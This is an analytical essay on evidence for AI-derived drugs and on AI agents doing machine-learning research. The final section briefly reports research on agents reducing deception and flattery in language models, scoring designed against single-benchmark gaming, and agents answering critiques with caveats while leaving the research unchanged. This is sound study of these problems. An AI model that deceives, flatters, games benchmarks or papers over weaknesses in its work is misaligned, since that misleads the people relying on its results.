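In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Their broad definition of "AI-discovered" covered new molecules and vaccines, existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs aimed at a target that AI had identified, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Of the 24 compounds with Phase I results, 21 had succeeded (87.5%). Only ten had Phase II results, and four of those had succeeded.

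By the standard formula for proportions, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 68 to 97% in Phase I and 12 to 74% in Phase II. The entire Phase I interval is above the usual range, so chance is unlikely to explain that result. The Phase II result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from less than a third of the usual 40% to nearly double it.

Jayatunga and colleagues considered the Phase II result, four passes out of ten, comparable to the historical average, while PitchBook used a 29% baseline and saw an improvement. But if each AI-derived drug had a 29% chance of passing, at least four out of ten would pass about a third of the time. Distinguishing a true pass rate of 40% from one of 29% would take roughly 140 completed Phase II trials. PitchBook also suggested that better choice of targets might explain the high Phase I pass rate, which is odd because Phase I trials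 hardly test whether the target was a good choice.

A newer analysis from the IQVIA Institute, which tracks drug development, has a better comparison group. It compares AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size, and its researchers verified that AI had been involved. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher share than among the other programmes. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-enabled programmes had finished Phase III to analyse, and Roland warns that the whole group is fairly small.

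Roland finds the Phase II result encouraging, because the rate would have dropped if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I. This is not a strong argument, because Phase I mostly removes drugs that are unsafe or that the body handles badly, rather than drugs that don't work. An average Phase II rate is what we would expect if AI designed molecules that were safer and easier for the body to handle, but aimed them at the usual targets.

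The Phase I gain would still be valuable if it lasted. Raising Phase I success from 50% to 75%, with everything else unchanged, would produce 50% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. But Phase II trials would fail at the same rate, so companies would still spend as much on Phase II and Phase III for each approved drug. Those phases account for most of the cost of trials.

PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a more hopeful Phase II result, with 45% of drugs from AI-based companies advancing, compared with 29% across the industry. That would be a large improvement, but the data are limited, and comparing against the whole industry brings back the problem that IQVIA avoided. Advancing also doesn't show that a drug works, since a small company with one promising drug has good reason to take it into Phase III after a mixed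 result.

Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, said that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few had completed late-stage trials. Insilico would benefit from claiming a higher rate. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) quotes him and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, who said "we don't have good computer models for patients".

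The pattern fits the poor-proxy explanation better than the blind-selection one, but the evidence is weak because the Phase II samples don't rule out a substantial improvement.

### Easy targets, old drugs and loose labels

AI-derived drugs may pass Phase I more often because their makers chose safer projects. Bender and colleagues argue that most of these programmes involve established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety and absorption are less likely. Roland's account supports part of this, since the largest share of the IQVIA programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and fewer used it to find the target.

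This makes the Phase II results look worse for AI, because drugs aimed at well-understood targets should work more often than average. But about half of the studies in the 2024 count were in cancer, where fewer than 5% of drugs get through all three phases, so an average result on that mix of diseases may be slightly better than it looks. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it.

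Repurposed drugs also inflate the Phase I success rate, because doctors have usually given them to people already, but they are unlikely to fully explain why it is so high. Even if every repurposed drug had passed, 18 of the 24 compounds would have to be repurposed for the others to have a success rate as low as 50%.

Companies use the term "AI-discovered" inconsistently. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, some apply it to a drug when AI only helped find the first promising compound, and others when AI drove the whole discovery process. Many of the reported outcomes also come from the companies themselves.

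Follow-up has been short as well. Of the 75 compounds in the 2024 count, 67 were still in trials in 2023, so most of their final results were unknown. A drug can also succeed in Phase I and go no further. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* gives the example of DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after Phase I despite a favourable safety profile. Companies sometimes stop projects for business reasons, so a stopped project does not always mean that the molecule failed.

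Some failures of AI-derived drugs resemble earlier failures in drug design. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical setbacks, reports that the AI company Exscientia stopped one programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect. A better molecule would probably not have helped. The same review lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) adds Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial.

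### Rentosertib and a target chosen by AI

Averages for AI-derived drugs mix those whose targets AI chose with those whose molecules it designed. AI did both for rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says that one of its AI programs picked the protein TNIK as a target for fibrosis and another generated and improved a molecule to block it. Singh (2026) says in *AI in drug discovery* that Insilico took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development, and that traditional methods would have needed three to four years.

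*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the Phase IIa trial, a small early test of efficacy, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The main evidence of benefit was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives these figures and reports that the researchers wanted larger and longer trials.

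A difference of almost 119 millilitres is promising, especially because current drugs for this disease can only slow the loss of lung function, not reverse it. But the 71 patients were divided between placebo and several doses, so each group was small enough that a few unusual patients could have changed its average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years. Insilico Medicine (2026) cites a further study in which patients' "biological age" fell on six measures, but these are also proxies, and nobody knows how well they predict survival or breathing in this disease.

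The Phase III trial should settle much of this. Insilico plans to give 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing which. The main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year. Doctors gave the first patient the drug in September 2026, and City News Service reports that the company expects the trial to run until the end of 2029. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after its start if all goes well.

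Xu says that no one had linked TNIK to fibrosis before the AI did. If he is right, success in Phase III would be good evidence that AI can find a useful target. Rational drug design mostly failed to show that it could do this. But TNIK would still be only one target, and a company that tries many should sometimes succeed by luck. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because either the target or the molecule could be at fault.

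### Zasocitinib and a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger, a company whose software uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. The Japanese drug company Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion upfront. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps immune cells pass on inflammatory signals. TYK2 was already a promising target because Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu works by blocking the same enzyme. Chu, in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, calls Sotyktu the first drug of its class.

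Takeda ran two Phase III trials with a combined 1,801 patients. They compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with Otezla, an older pill. After 16 weeks, about 70% of the patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* gives separate results for the scalp, which is hard to treat:

| Clear or almost clear scalp at week 16 | First trial | Second trial |
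|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 77% | 74% |
| Otezla | 42% | 30% |
| Placebo | 7% | 13% |

A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. That puts Sotyktu at roughly 14%. According to Fierce Biotech, the two drugs bind to TYK2 in slightly different ways, and zasocitinib's binding keeps the inflammatory signals blocked for 24 hours.

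Zasocitinib is a success for molecular design. Both drugs block TYK2, so the choice of target can't explain why zasocitinib cleared the skin of so many more patients. The result also shows that a better molecule can improve efficacy as well as safety, and so could raise Phase II success rates. But zasocitinib's designers didn't have to find out whether blocking TYK2 would help. They were also working on a disease where researchers can see a drug's effect on the skin within weeks, and clear skin is what patients want.

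Trade publications call zasocitinib "AI-designed", but the practice of calculating binding from physics developed directly from the structure-based design of the 1980s. A strict definition of AI that required the software to learn from data might exclude zasocitinib, the AI field's most advanced success.

### Approvals

As of the latest reports from 2026, no regulator had approved a new drug that AI discovered or designed. Singh wrote in February that the FDA had approved none, and Scientific Computing World later reported that none had completed clinical trials and reached patients. Zasocitinib will probably be the first, if the label "AI-derived" is applied broadly. Takeda says the FDA has accepted its application for priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug.

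Under a definition as broad as the one in the 2024 count, baricitinib already qualifies as an approved AI-derived drug. In 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an approved arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. AI contributed a good idea about the disease, but the project did not require finding a new molecule or showing that an untested one was safe.

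Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. They quote the Perspective in which Bender and colleagues call AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". A lack of approvals would be a weak criticism by itself because drug development is slow, but many of AI's supporters had promised that AI would make development much faster. Roland reports that in 2025 the industry's development times matched the longest of the past decade, partly because trials were slow to enrol patients.

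## Companies built on AI-run experiments

The trial averages for AI-derived drugs combine companies with different ideas about what drug research was missing. Some think it lacked enough experimental data, and others think it lacked human data or well-designed molecules. Each company has in effect used its investors' money to test its idea, although the results come slowly and mostly through press releases. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, offers the most evidence because it has tested several drugs in patients.

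### Recursion's general assay

Recursion's founding hypothesis was that a disease changes how cells look, and that a drug which makes them look healthy again may treat the disease. Robots grow human cells in small wells, switch off a gene to imitate a disease, add a compound, stain the cells with fluorescent dyes and photograph them. A neural network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. Software then measures how much closer the compound has brought the diseased cells' numbers to those of healthy cells.

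Suppose losing a gene moves the cells 10 units away from healthy. One compound moves them 8 units back but also 6 units in an unrelated direction, so they end up 6.3 units from healthy (the square root of 2² + 6²). A second compound moves them only 5 units back but causes no other change, so they end up 5 units away. The second ranks higher, although the first corrects more of the disease. This comparison would not be possible with a test of binding to a single protein.

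The same dyes, cameras and software work for many diseases, so Recursion can automate one assay and reuse it. But nobody designed this score to predict whether patients with a particular disease will get better. Its ρ could be high for one disease and close to zero for another, and the photographs don't show which diseases have a high ρ.

Recursion (2025) says it can run up to millions of experiments a week. For Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, it grew more than a trillion cells from reprogrammed stem cells and used some of them to map what happens to neurons when each gene in the genome is switched off. If switching off an unfamiliar gene changes neurons in the same way as switching off a known disease gene, the unfamiliar gene may lead to a new drug target. In November, Recursion (2025) announced that a second map, of the brain's immune cells, had earned it $30 million and brought its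 total payments from partners to more than $500 million. Large drug companies clearly want the maps, but Roche and Genentech paid for this one on delivery, years before anyone could know whether it predicts anything in patients.

### The failure of REC-994

The method's first drug came from research that Recursion's co-founder Chris Gibson began as a graduate student in Utah. *Strategy for Identifying Repurposed Drugs for the Treatment of Cerebral Cavernous Malformation* (Gibson, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) describes a search for existing drugs to treat a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. The inherited form usually comes from losing one of three genes.

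They silenced one of these genes, CCM2, in cells from human skin vessels. This disrupted the junctions between the cells, and they used automated imaging to look for drugs that reversed the damage. *Bringing CCM into a dish*, a review of laboratory models for the disease, describes three further steps: a test of how well a layer of cells worked as a barrier, a measurement of how much the skin vessels leaked in mice without the gene, and MRI scans. A form of vitamin D and a compound called tempol passed these tests, and Recursion developed tempol as REC-994.

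The Phase II trial enrolled 62 patients, who took a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. After a year, the total volume of the lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo, according to Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025). With about 20 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The low dose did no better than the placebo. Patients on the drug did not report feeling better, according to Fierce Biotech's *Recursion's phase 2 brain disease trial yields scant evidence of efficacy*. Recursion designed the trial to look for signs of benefit, and the trial was too small to prove one.

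Most patients who finished the year stayed on for a longer study. Those who switched from placebo to the high dose showed no promising change in their scans or daily functioning. Those who had taken the high dose from the start ended up similar to untreated patients. Recursion stopped the programme in May 2025, more than ten years after the original screen.

Poor selection is unlikely to explain this failure. The original library contained only known drugs, so a better molecule may well exist, but tempol had already passed the tests in cells and mice. Either too little of it reached the lesions or the tests were a poor guide to the disease. The tests may have been a poor guide because the cells had only just lost the gene, while the patients' lesions were already established. A drug that corrects the effects of recent gene loss may do little for established lesions.

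The result counts against the idea that single-gene diseases are a safe place to use an automated laboratory. Gibson's team had the right gene, human cells and four tests in a row, and still got the wrong answer. Nobody could have checked the tests against an effective drug, because none existed. Analysts quoted in Citeline's *Recursion’s REC-994 Passes Phase II* said it wasn't even clear what a good trial result would look like.

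### The merger and the cuts

In November 2024, Recursion merged with Exscientia, an Oxford company that used AI to design molecules. Recursion could find an interesting effect in cells, and Exscientia could design a molecule to produce it. Both companies were expensive to run, and together they used about $606 million in cash in 2024, before counting payments from partners.

Six months later the merged company stopped developing or tried to sell three drugs that were in human trials, including REC-994. REC-2282, for an inherited condition that causes tumours on nerves, had shrunk few tumours. REC-3964, for a gut infection, faced a commercial problem because other treatments had already cut the recurrence rate to about 5%. Recursion also paused a cancer drug, REC-4539, while it considered whether the drug could compete. It later resumed development, and Recursion (2026) reported in May that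 the first patient had received the drug.

The company saved money partly by reducing its drug discovery capacity. Its finance chief said it could restore the capacity later, but a business really limited by the number of experiments it could run would presumably have made that cut last.

Ordinary attrition could explain Recursion's whole record. Four of its own drugs had reached mid-stage trials, and one of them, REC-4881, is still being tested. If each had the usual 29 to 40% chance of getting through Phase II, there would be a 48 to 67% chance that at most one succeeds. The assay could still be at fault, because the usual failure rate is what the whole industry gets from mediocre proxies, and Recursion's imaging was supposed to beat it. Four drugs are too few to show whether it does, particularly as one was dropped for commercial reasons. REC-994 is the only case where the evidence points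 fairly clearly to a fault in the assay.

### REC-4881 and Recursion at the end of 2026

The drug REC-4881 is the best evidence in the assay's favour. It is meant for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which a faulty APC gene causes large numbers of polyps in the gut, some of which can become cancerous. Recursion's imaging suggested that blocking the proteins MEK1 and MEK2, as REC-4881 does, makes cells without APC look healthier. Recursion (2026) reported in November that 13 of 15 patients had fewer or smaller polyps after 12 weeks on the drug, with a median reduction of 47%. Twelve weeks after stopping treatment, 11 of the 13 patients doctors could assess were still below their starting level.

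This trial had no placebo group, so the doctors counting polyps knew that every patient had taken the drug. But a median reduction of almost half is hard to dismiss, and the earliest results, from only six patients, were similar. REC-994 and REC-4881 both came from imaging cells that had lost a single disease gene. REC-4881 may have done better because a polyp is itself a growth of cells without working APC, so the cells in the dish are closer to what doctors need to treat. If so, the same general assay has a useful ρ for one disease and a poor one for another.

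Recursion's placebo-controlled Phase III trial should start in the second half of 2027, with about 200 adults who have already had bowel surgery. According to Recursion (2026), the FDA has agreed that removing a polyp at least 10 millimetres across can count as a bad outcome in the main measure. MarketBeat's *Recursion Pharmaceuticals Targets 2027 Phase 3 Trial After FDA Alignment* adds that precancerous changes and the need for surgery will count too. To make its case, the company used language models to analyse about 256,000 doctors' notes on some 1,000 patients. Applying AI to the choice of measure is rarer than applying it to the search for molecules, and possibly more valuable here, because a trial that had to wait for cancers would take far longer.

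The cancer drug REC-1245 is the fullest test of the merged company's system, since the system's software contributed the target, the molecule and the choice of patients. Recursion says it took 18 months and 204 compounds to reach a candidate. Among the first 12 patients on the higher doses, three had tumours that shrank substantially, and follow-up scans confirmed two of these responses. The results are encouraging in patients for whom other drugs had failed, but 12 patients are far too few to compare the drug with an existing treatment.

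By November 2026 Recursion listed five drugs of its own and no longer listed two cancer drugs inherited from Exscientia. After selling new shares, it expected its cash to last into 2029, with annual spending below $375 million. Sanofi had chosen a molecule from their partnership to enter human trials in 2027.

Genentech had also chosen its first target from the neuron maps. According to Recursion (2026), the two companies tested the map's predictions in stages and kept only targets that passed every stage. The last stage tested whether changing the target altered signs of the disease. Some of the company's effort therefore goes into validity, although the signs of disease are still observed only in the laboratory. The project has no molecule yet, so a result in patients is many years away.

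### Lila Sciences and its deal with Amazon

Lila Sciences, which the investment firm Flagship Pioneering started in 2023, wants AI to choose experiments and evaluate their results in a closed loop, for almost any science. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, told Reuters that the bottleneck for AI in science is "verification in reality". On this hypothesis, a model trained on scientific papers runs out of useful things to learn, and new experiments keep it improving.

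Investors like the idea. Lila had raised $550 million by October 2025, according to The Pharma Letter's *Lila Sciences* (2025), and leased about 235,000 square feet in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for its future laboratories. That month's fundraising valued it at more than $1.3 billion. By December 2026 it was discussing another round at a much higher valuation.

The published results are harder to assess. Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs* lists the company's early claims, including hundreds of new antibodies and other binding molecules, and genetic medicines that outperform ones already on sale. Lila says it has made thousands of discoveries. But drug discovery was already going well at finding molecules that bind, and a thousand molecules that score highly in Lila's own tests could all fail for the same reason. In August 2026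 the company also made a claim about a CAR-T therapy, a treatment that uses engineered immune cells, in primates. This too is Lila's own claim, though primates are a more demanding test than cells in a dish.

Exame's *Startup avaliada em US$ 1,23 bilhão aposta em IA para acelerar ciência* (2025) reports that von Maltzahn wanted teams of human scientists to compete against Lila's models. If both sides had the same robots and budget, the contest would tell investors more than a count of discoveries, because it would separate the value of AI selection from the value of having many robots.

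The agreement with Amazon, announced on 1 December 2026, should also produce results that outsiders can judge. Amazon will spend up to $100 million on work in Lila's laboratories, starting with four problems: cooling data centres with less energy, making lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, finding heat-sealable coatings for packaging, and reducing the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Lila had done little work in these areas, but the speed of a trial project impressed Amazon's staff.

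Amazon will own whatever the programme discovers, and its own scientists will supply the ideas. Lila gets a share of the revenue only when Lila's scientists drive a discovery. Lila has also promised not to share what it learns from Amazon with other customers. Such promises are normal commercial practice, but this one weakens the argument that every experiment makes the system better at the next one, because lessons about Amazon's coolants can't help a drug company that rents the same robots.

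### Other bets on the same problem

Periodic Labs has a similar hypothesis to Lila's but concentrates on physics and chemistry. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, started it in 2025 with $300 million. Cubuk co-authored the disputed A-Lab paper, so the company should be aware that robots can easily misidentify powders. One of its aims is to find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than today's. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, which a laboratory can check within hours by cooling a sample and measuring its resistance.

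Daphne Koller founded the drug company insitro in 2018 to combine human genetic and clinical records with experiments on human cells. She blames most drug failures on badly chosen targets. Insitro also uses automation, but to measure biology that nobody has measured, and then uses machine learning to search the results for targets. If Koller is right, its drugs should pass Phase II trials more often than other companies' drugs, even if it finds them no faster.

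Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet set up in 2021, builds on AlphaFold to predict how a molecule will fit a protein, so that chemists make and test fewer molecules. Eli Lilly and Novartis became partners in 2024, and the company raised $600 million the following year. Its approach is structure-based design with far better tools, and it still carries the risk of designing superb molecules for the wrong targets. However, zasocitinib's advantage over Sotyktu suggests that a superb molecule for the right target would be worth a lot.

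Ginkgo sells laboratory work as a service, so it earns money whether or not the customer's idea was good. Its projects, according to Yellowstone Public Radio, include microbes for better fertiliser, proteins that make snow or ice, and a good deal of drug research. Customers still choose what to measure. Reshma Shetty, one of the founders, says she used to rush the design of her experiments to leave time for pipetting, and now spends longer on the design because the robots work overnight. Automating the lab work may therefore lead to better-chosen experiments even when a person still chooses them.

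| Company | Hypothesis | Main investment | A result that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | The look of a cell can guide treatment for many diseases | Throughput, with some recent work on validity | REC-4881 beats placebo in Phase III |
| Lila Sciences | Fast cycles of real experiments produce discoveries in any field | Throughput and selection | An Amazon material works in daily use |
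| Periodic Labs | The same, for physics and chemistry | Throughput and selection | Other laboratories reproduce a useful new material |
| insitro | Human data reveal better targets | Validity | Its drugs pass Phase II unusually often |
| Isomorphic Labs | Accurate design software makes better drugs | Selection before the laboratory | Its drugs beat others with the same target |
| Ginkgo | Scientists get more done with rented robots | Throughput | Customers get better results for the same budget |

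Only insitro has invested mainly in validity, and the other companies probably have commercial reasons not to. A company can sell throughput immediately, by the experiment or by the map. Better predictions of what happens in patients are worth more in the end, but showing that they are better takes years, and the company has to stay in business until then.

### Why materials may suit the loop better

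None of Amazon's four problems involves disease. Avoiding disease may be sensible for a company with Lila's system, because a materials laboratory can often measure the property it wants, or something very close to it. For example, Sisson reports that the A-Lab tests how easily ions move through battery materials. A ρ of 0.8 or more is plausible for a measurement like that, and at that level extra throughput is valuable.

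Direct measurement can still mislead. In 2023 a sudden drop in the electrical resistance of a Korean sample, LK-99, persuaded some people that the material was a room-temperature superconductor, but an impurity had caused the drop. Other laboratories found this within weeks because they could make the material themselves and measure it in several ways, whereas a false lead in Alzheimer's research can last for years.

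Materials researchers can also check a proxy by testing candidates that it rejected, which drug companies can't do in patients. Amazon could put 30 coolants into a test rack, including some that scored badly on the laboratory test, and compare their scores with their performance. If the correlation were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.62 to 0.90, which is precise enough to justify trusting the test. If it were near zero, Lila could replace the test before running thousands more experiments with it.

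In materials, the main difficulty comes after the laboratory test. Amazon says that a material often passes that test and then fails because it costs too much, wears out quickly or can't be made in large quantities. The physics of large vessels accounts for part of this gap between laboratory and practical use. A vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the surface, so each litre has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. A recipe that an optimiser has tuned in small vials may therefore overheat in a factory. Nobody can run thousands of pilot plants the way robots can run thousands of tests on a gram of powder.

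Durability is slow to measure for the same reason that patient outcomes are. Engineers can speed up the test with heat. By a common rule of thumb, a chemical reaction doubles in speed with every 10 degrees of warming, so a coating kept 40 degrees hotter than normal ages 16 times as fast, and a ten-year test takes about seven and a half months. But the hotter coating may fail in a way the cooler one never would. The accelerated test is therefore a proxy, and engineers have to check its ρ as they would for any other proxy.

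Some useful materials have taken decades to get past this stage. The first superconductors that worked above the temperature of liquid nitrogen, found in 1987, were brittle ceramics, and making them into long, flexible wires proved much harder than discovering them. A loop that optimised only the temperature at which a material superconducts would find more brittle ceramics.

Amazon says it will count a material as a discovery only when it works outside the laboratory. If it does, its four problems should also show how much the speed of the final test matters. The packaging coating is probably the easiest to test, since a machine can seal a packet, soak it, heat it and drop it in an afternoon. The coolant has to stay stable in a full data centre, and the fuel catalyst has to last and be cheap to produce. The quantum material may be the slowest to test, because it has to keep reducing errors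 inside a working device while the device computes.

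## Automated experiments in machine learning

Machine learning experiments are programs, so researchers avoid most of the delays in developing a new coolant or drug, such as waiting for a robot to handle samples or for a disease to progress. An AI agent can change a training method, try it on a small model and read the score within an hour. If closed loops can transform any field quickly, it should be this one. Machine learning has also had a period of brute-force search.

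### Neural architecture search

In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to automate the design of neural networks, including the choice of operations and how to connect them. In neural architecture search, software proposed a design, trained it, scored it and used the score to choose the next one. It made these choices using simulated evolution, Bayesian optimisation, or a second neural network that learned which designs scored well. The first systems trained every candidate fully, which took thousands of GPU-days (one graphics chip running for a day).

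*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared these methods with choosing designs at random. Random search was given one advantage, early stopping: many candidates were trained briefly, the worst were dropped, and the rest were trained for longer. On a standard language test, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a leading method. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a standard image test, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS.

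A newer method called DARTS still beat this version of random search. Li and Talwalkar then let all the candidates share one set of trained weights, so that none had to be trained from scratch. With this change, random search gave the best result of any architecture search on the language test. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from major conferences that introduced new search methods, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

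So the elaborate selection rules had added little. Most of the efficiency gain came from faster scoring, which cut the computation for a search by a factor of 10 to 1,000 but made each score less accurate. The lost accuracy was acceptable because the faster scores still ranked designs fairly well, and a researcher could fully train the top-ranked design to check it.

Some recent systems have a language model write programs, then mutate and recombine the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared these systems with two simpler methods, one of which was to ask the model for many independent programs and keep the best. At the same budget, at least one of the simpler methods matched or beat the more elaborate system in every setting. Changing the range of programs to search mattered more than changing the search method.

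Language models have also struggled to beat classical methods at tuning training settings. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), classical methods consistently beat language models when both chose from the same fixed list of settings, although a hybrid of the two did best. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that one language-model tuner looked efficient mainly because it started from a good default configuration. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points.

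Random search works in these cases because people have already defined a range in which most candidates run and many are good. It would presumably fail at rewriting a program, since nearly every random edit breaks the code. Language models should have their largest advantage over simple methods on tasks like that.

### Agents with a fixed score

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model. The new model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

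Claude repeatedly selects a change, executes it and times the result, which requires little interpretation. Running time is also what an engineer wants to reduce, so the score is hardly a proxy. But the factor of 52 applies to one piece of code that had plenty of room for improvement, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents the harder problem of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program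 then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing only one benchmark. The score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

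The agents reduced all ten failures. For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Optimising several benchmarks has an advantage similar to that of testing a drug in several disease models, each with its own faults.

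Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven because the people submitted each idea once and saw no results, while the agents tried about 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores contained normally distributed random error, the top score would on average overstate its method's quality by 2.6 standard deviations of that error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

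Here the agents chose the methods and used results to decide what to try next, but people had decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, so human advice about methods may already help little on problems with a clear score.

### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional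 money for GPUs. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. However, the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

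The agents started with hypotheses similar to those the human authors had started with, so their initial choice of ideas was not the main problem. But they rejected good hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a small test would detect a real effect 30% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. A negative result would lower the probability only to 42%. The agents misinterpreted results like this as refutations.

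The agents also stopped exploring too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had to consult AI reviewers, which found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

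Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which could have made them less sympathetic to a different approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues used the same graders and agents for both engineering and research, and the agents did much better at engineering.

A larger experiment gives a more favourable picture of agents' rigour. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks on the research platform alphaXiv. Two AI judges scored 202 of them against comparable human papers. The agents' studies averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human papers. For novelty, they averaged 7.05, compared with 7.45. People set the general directions and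 budgets, and the agents often picked familiar topics or small variations on existing tests. The scores depend on the AI judges' standards, and in Kirgis's experiment one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised.

Agents' judgement may be improving. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the figures show progress between models but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

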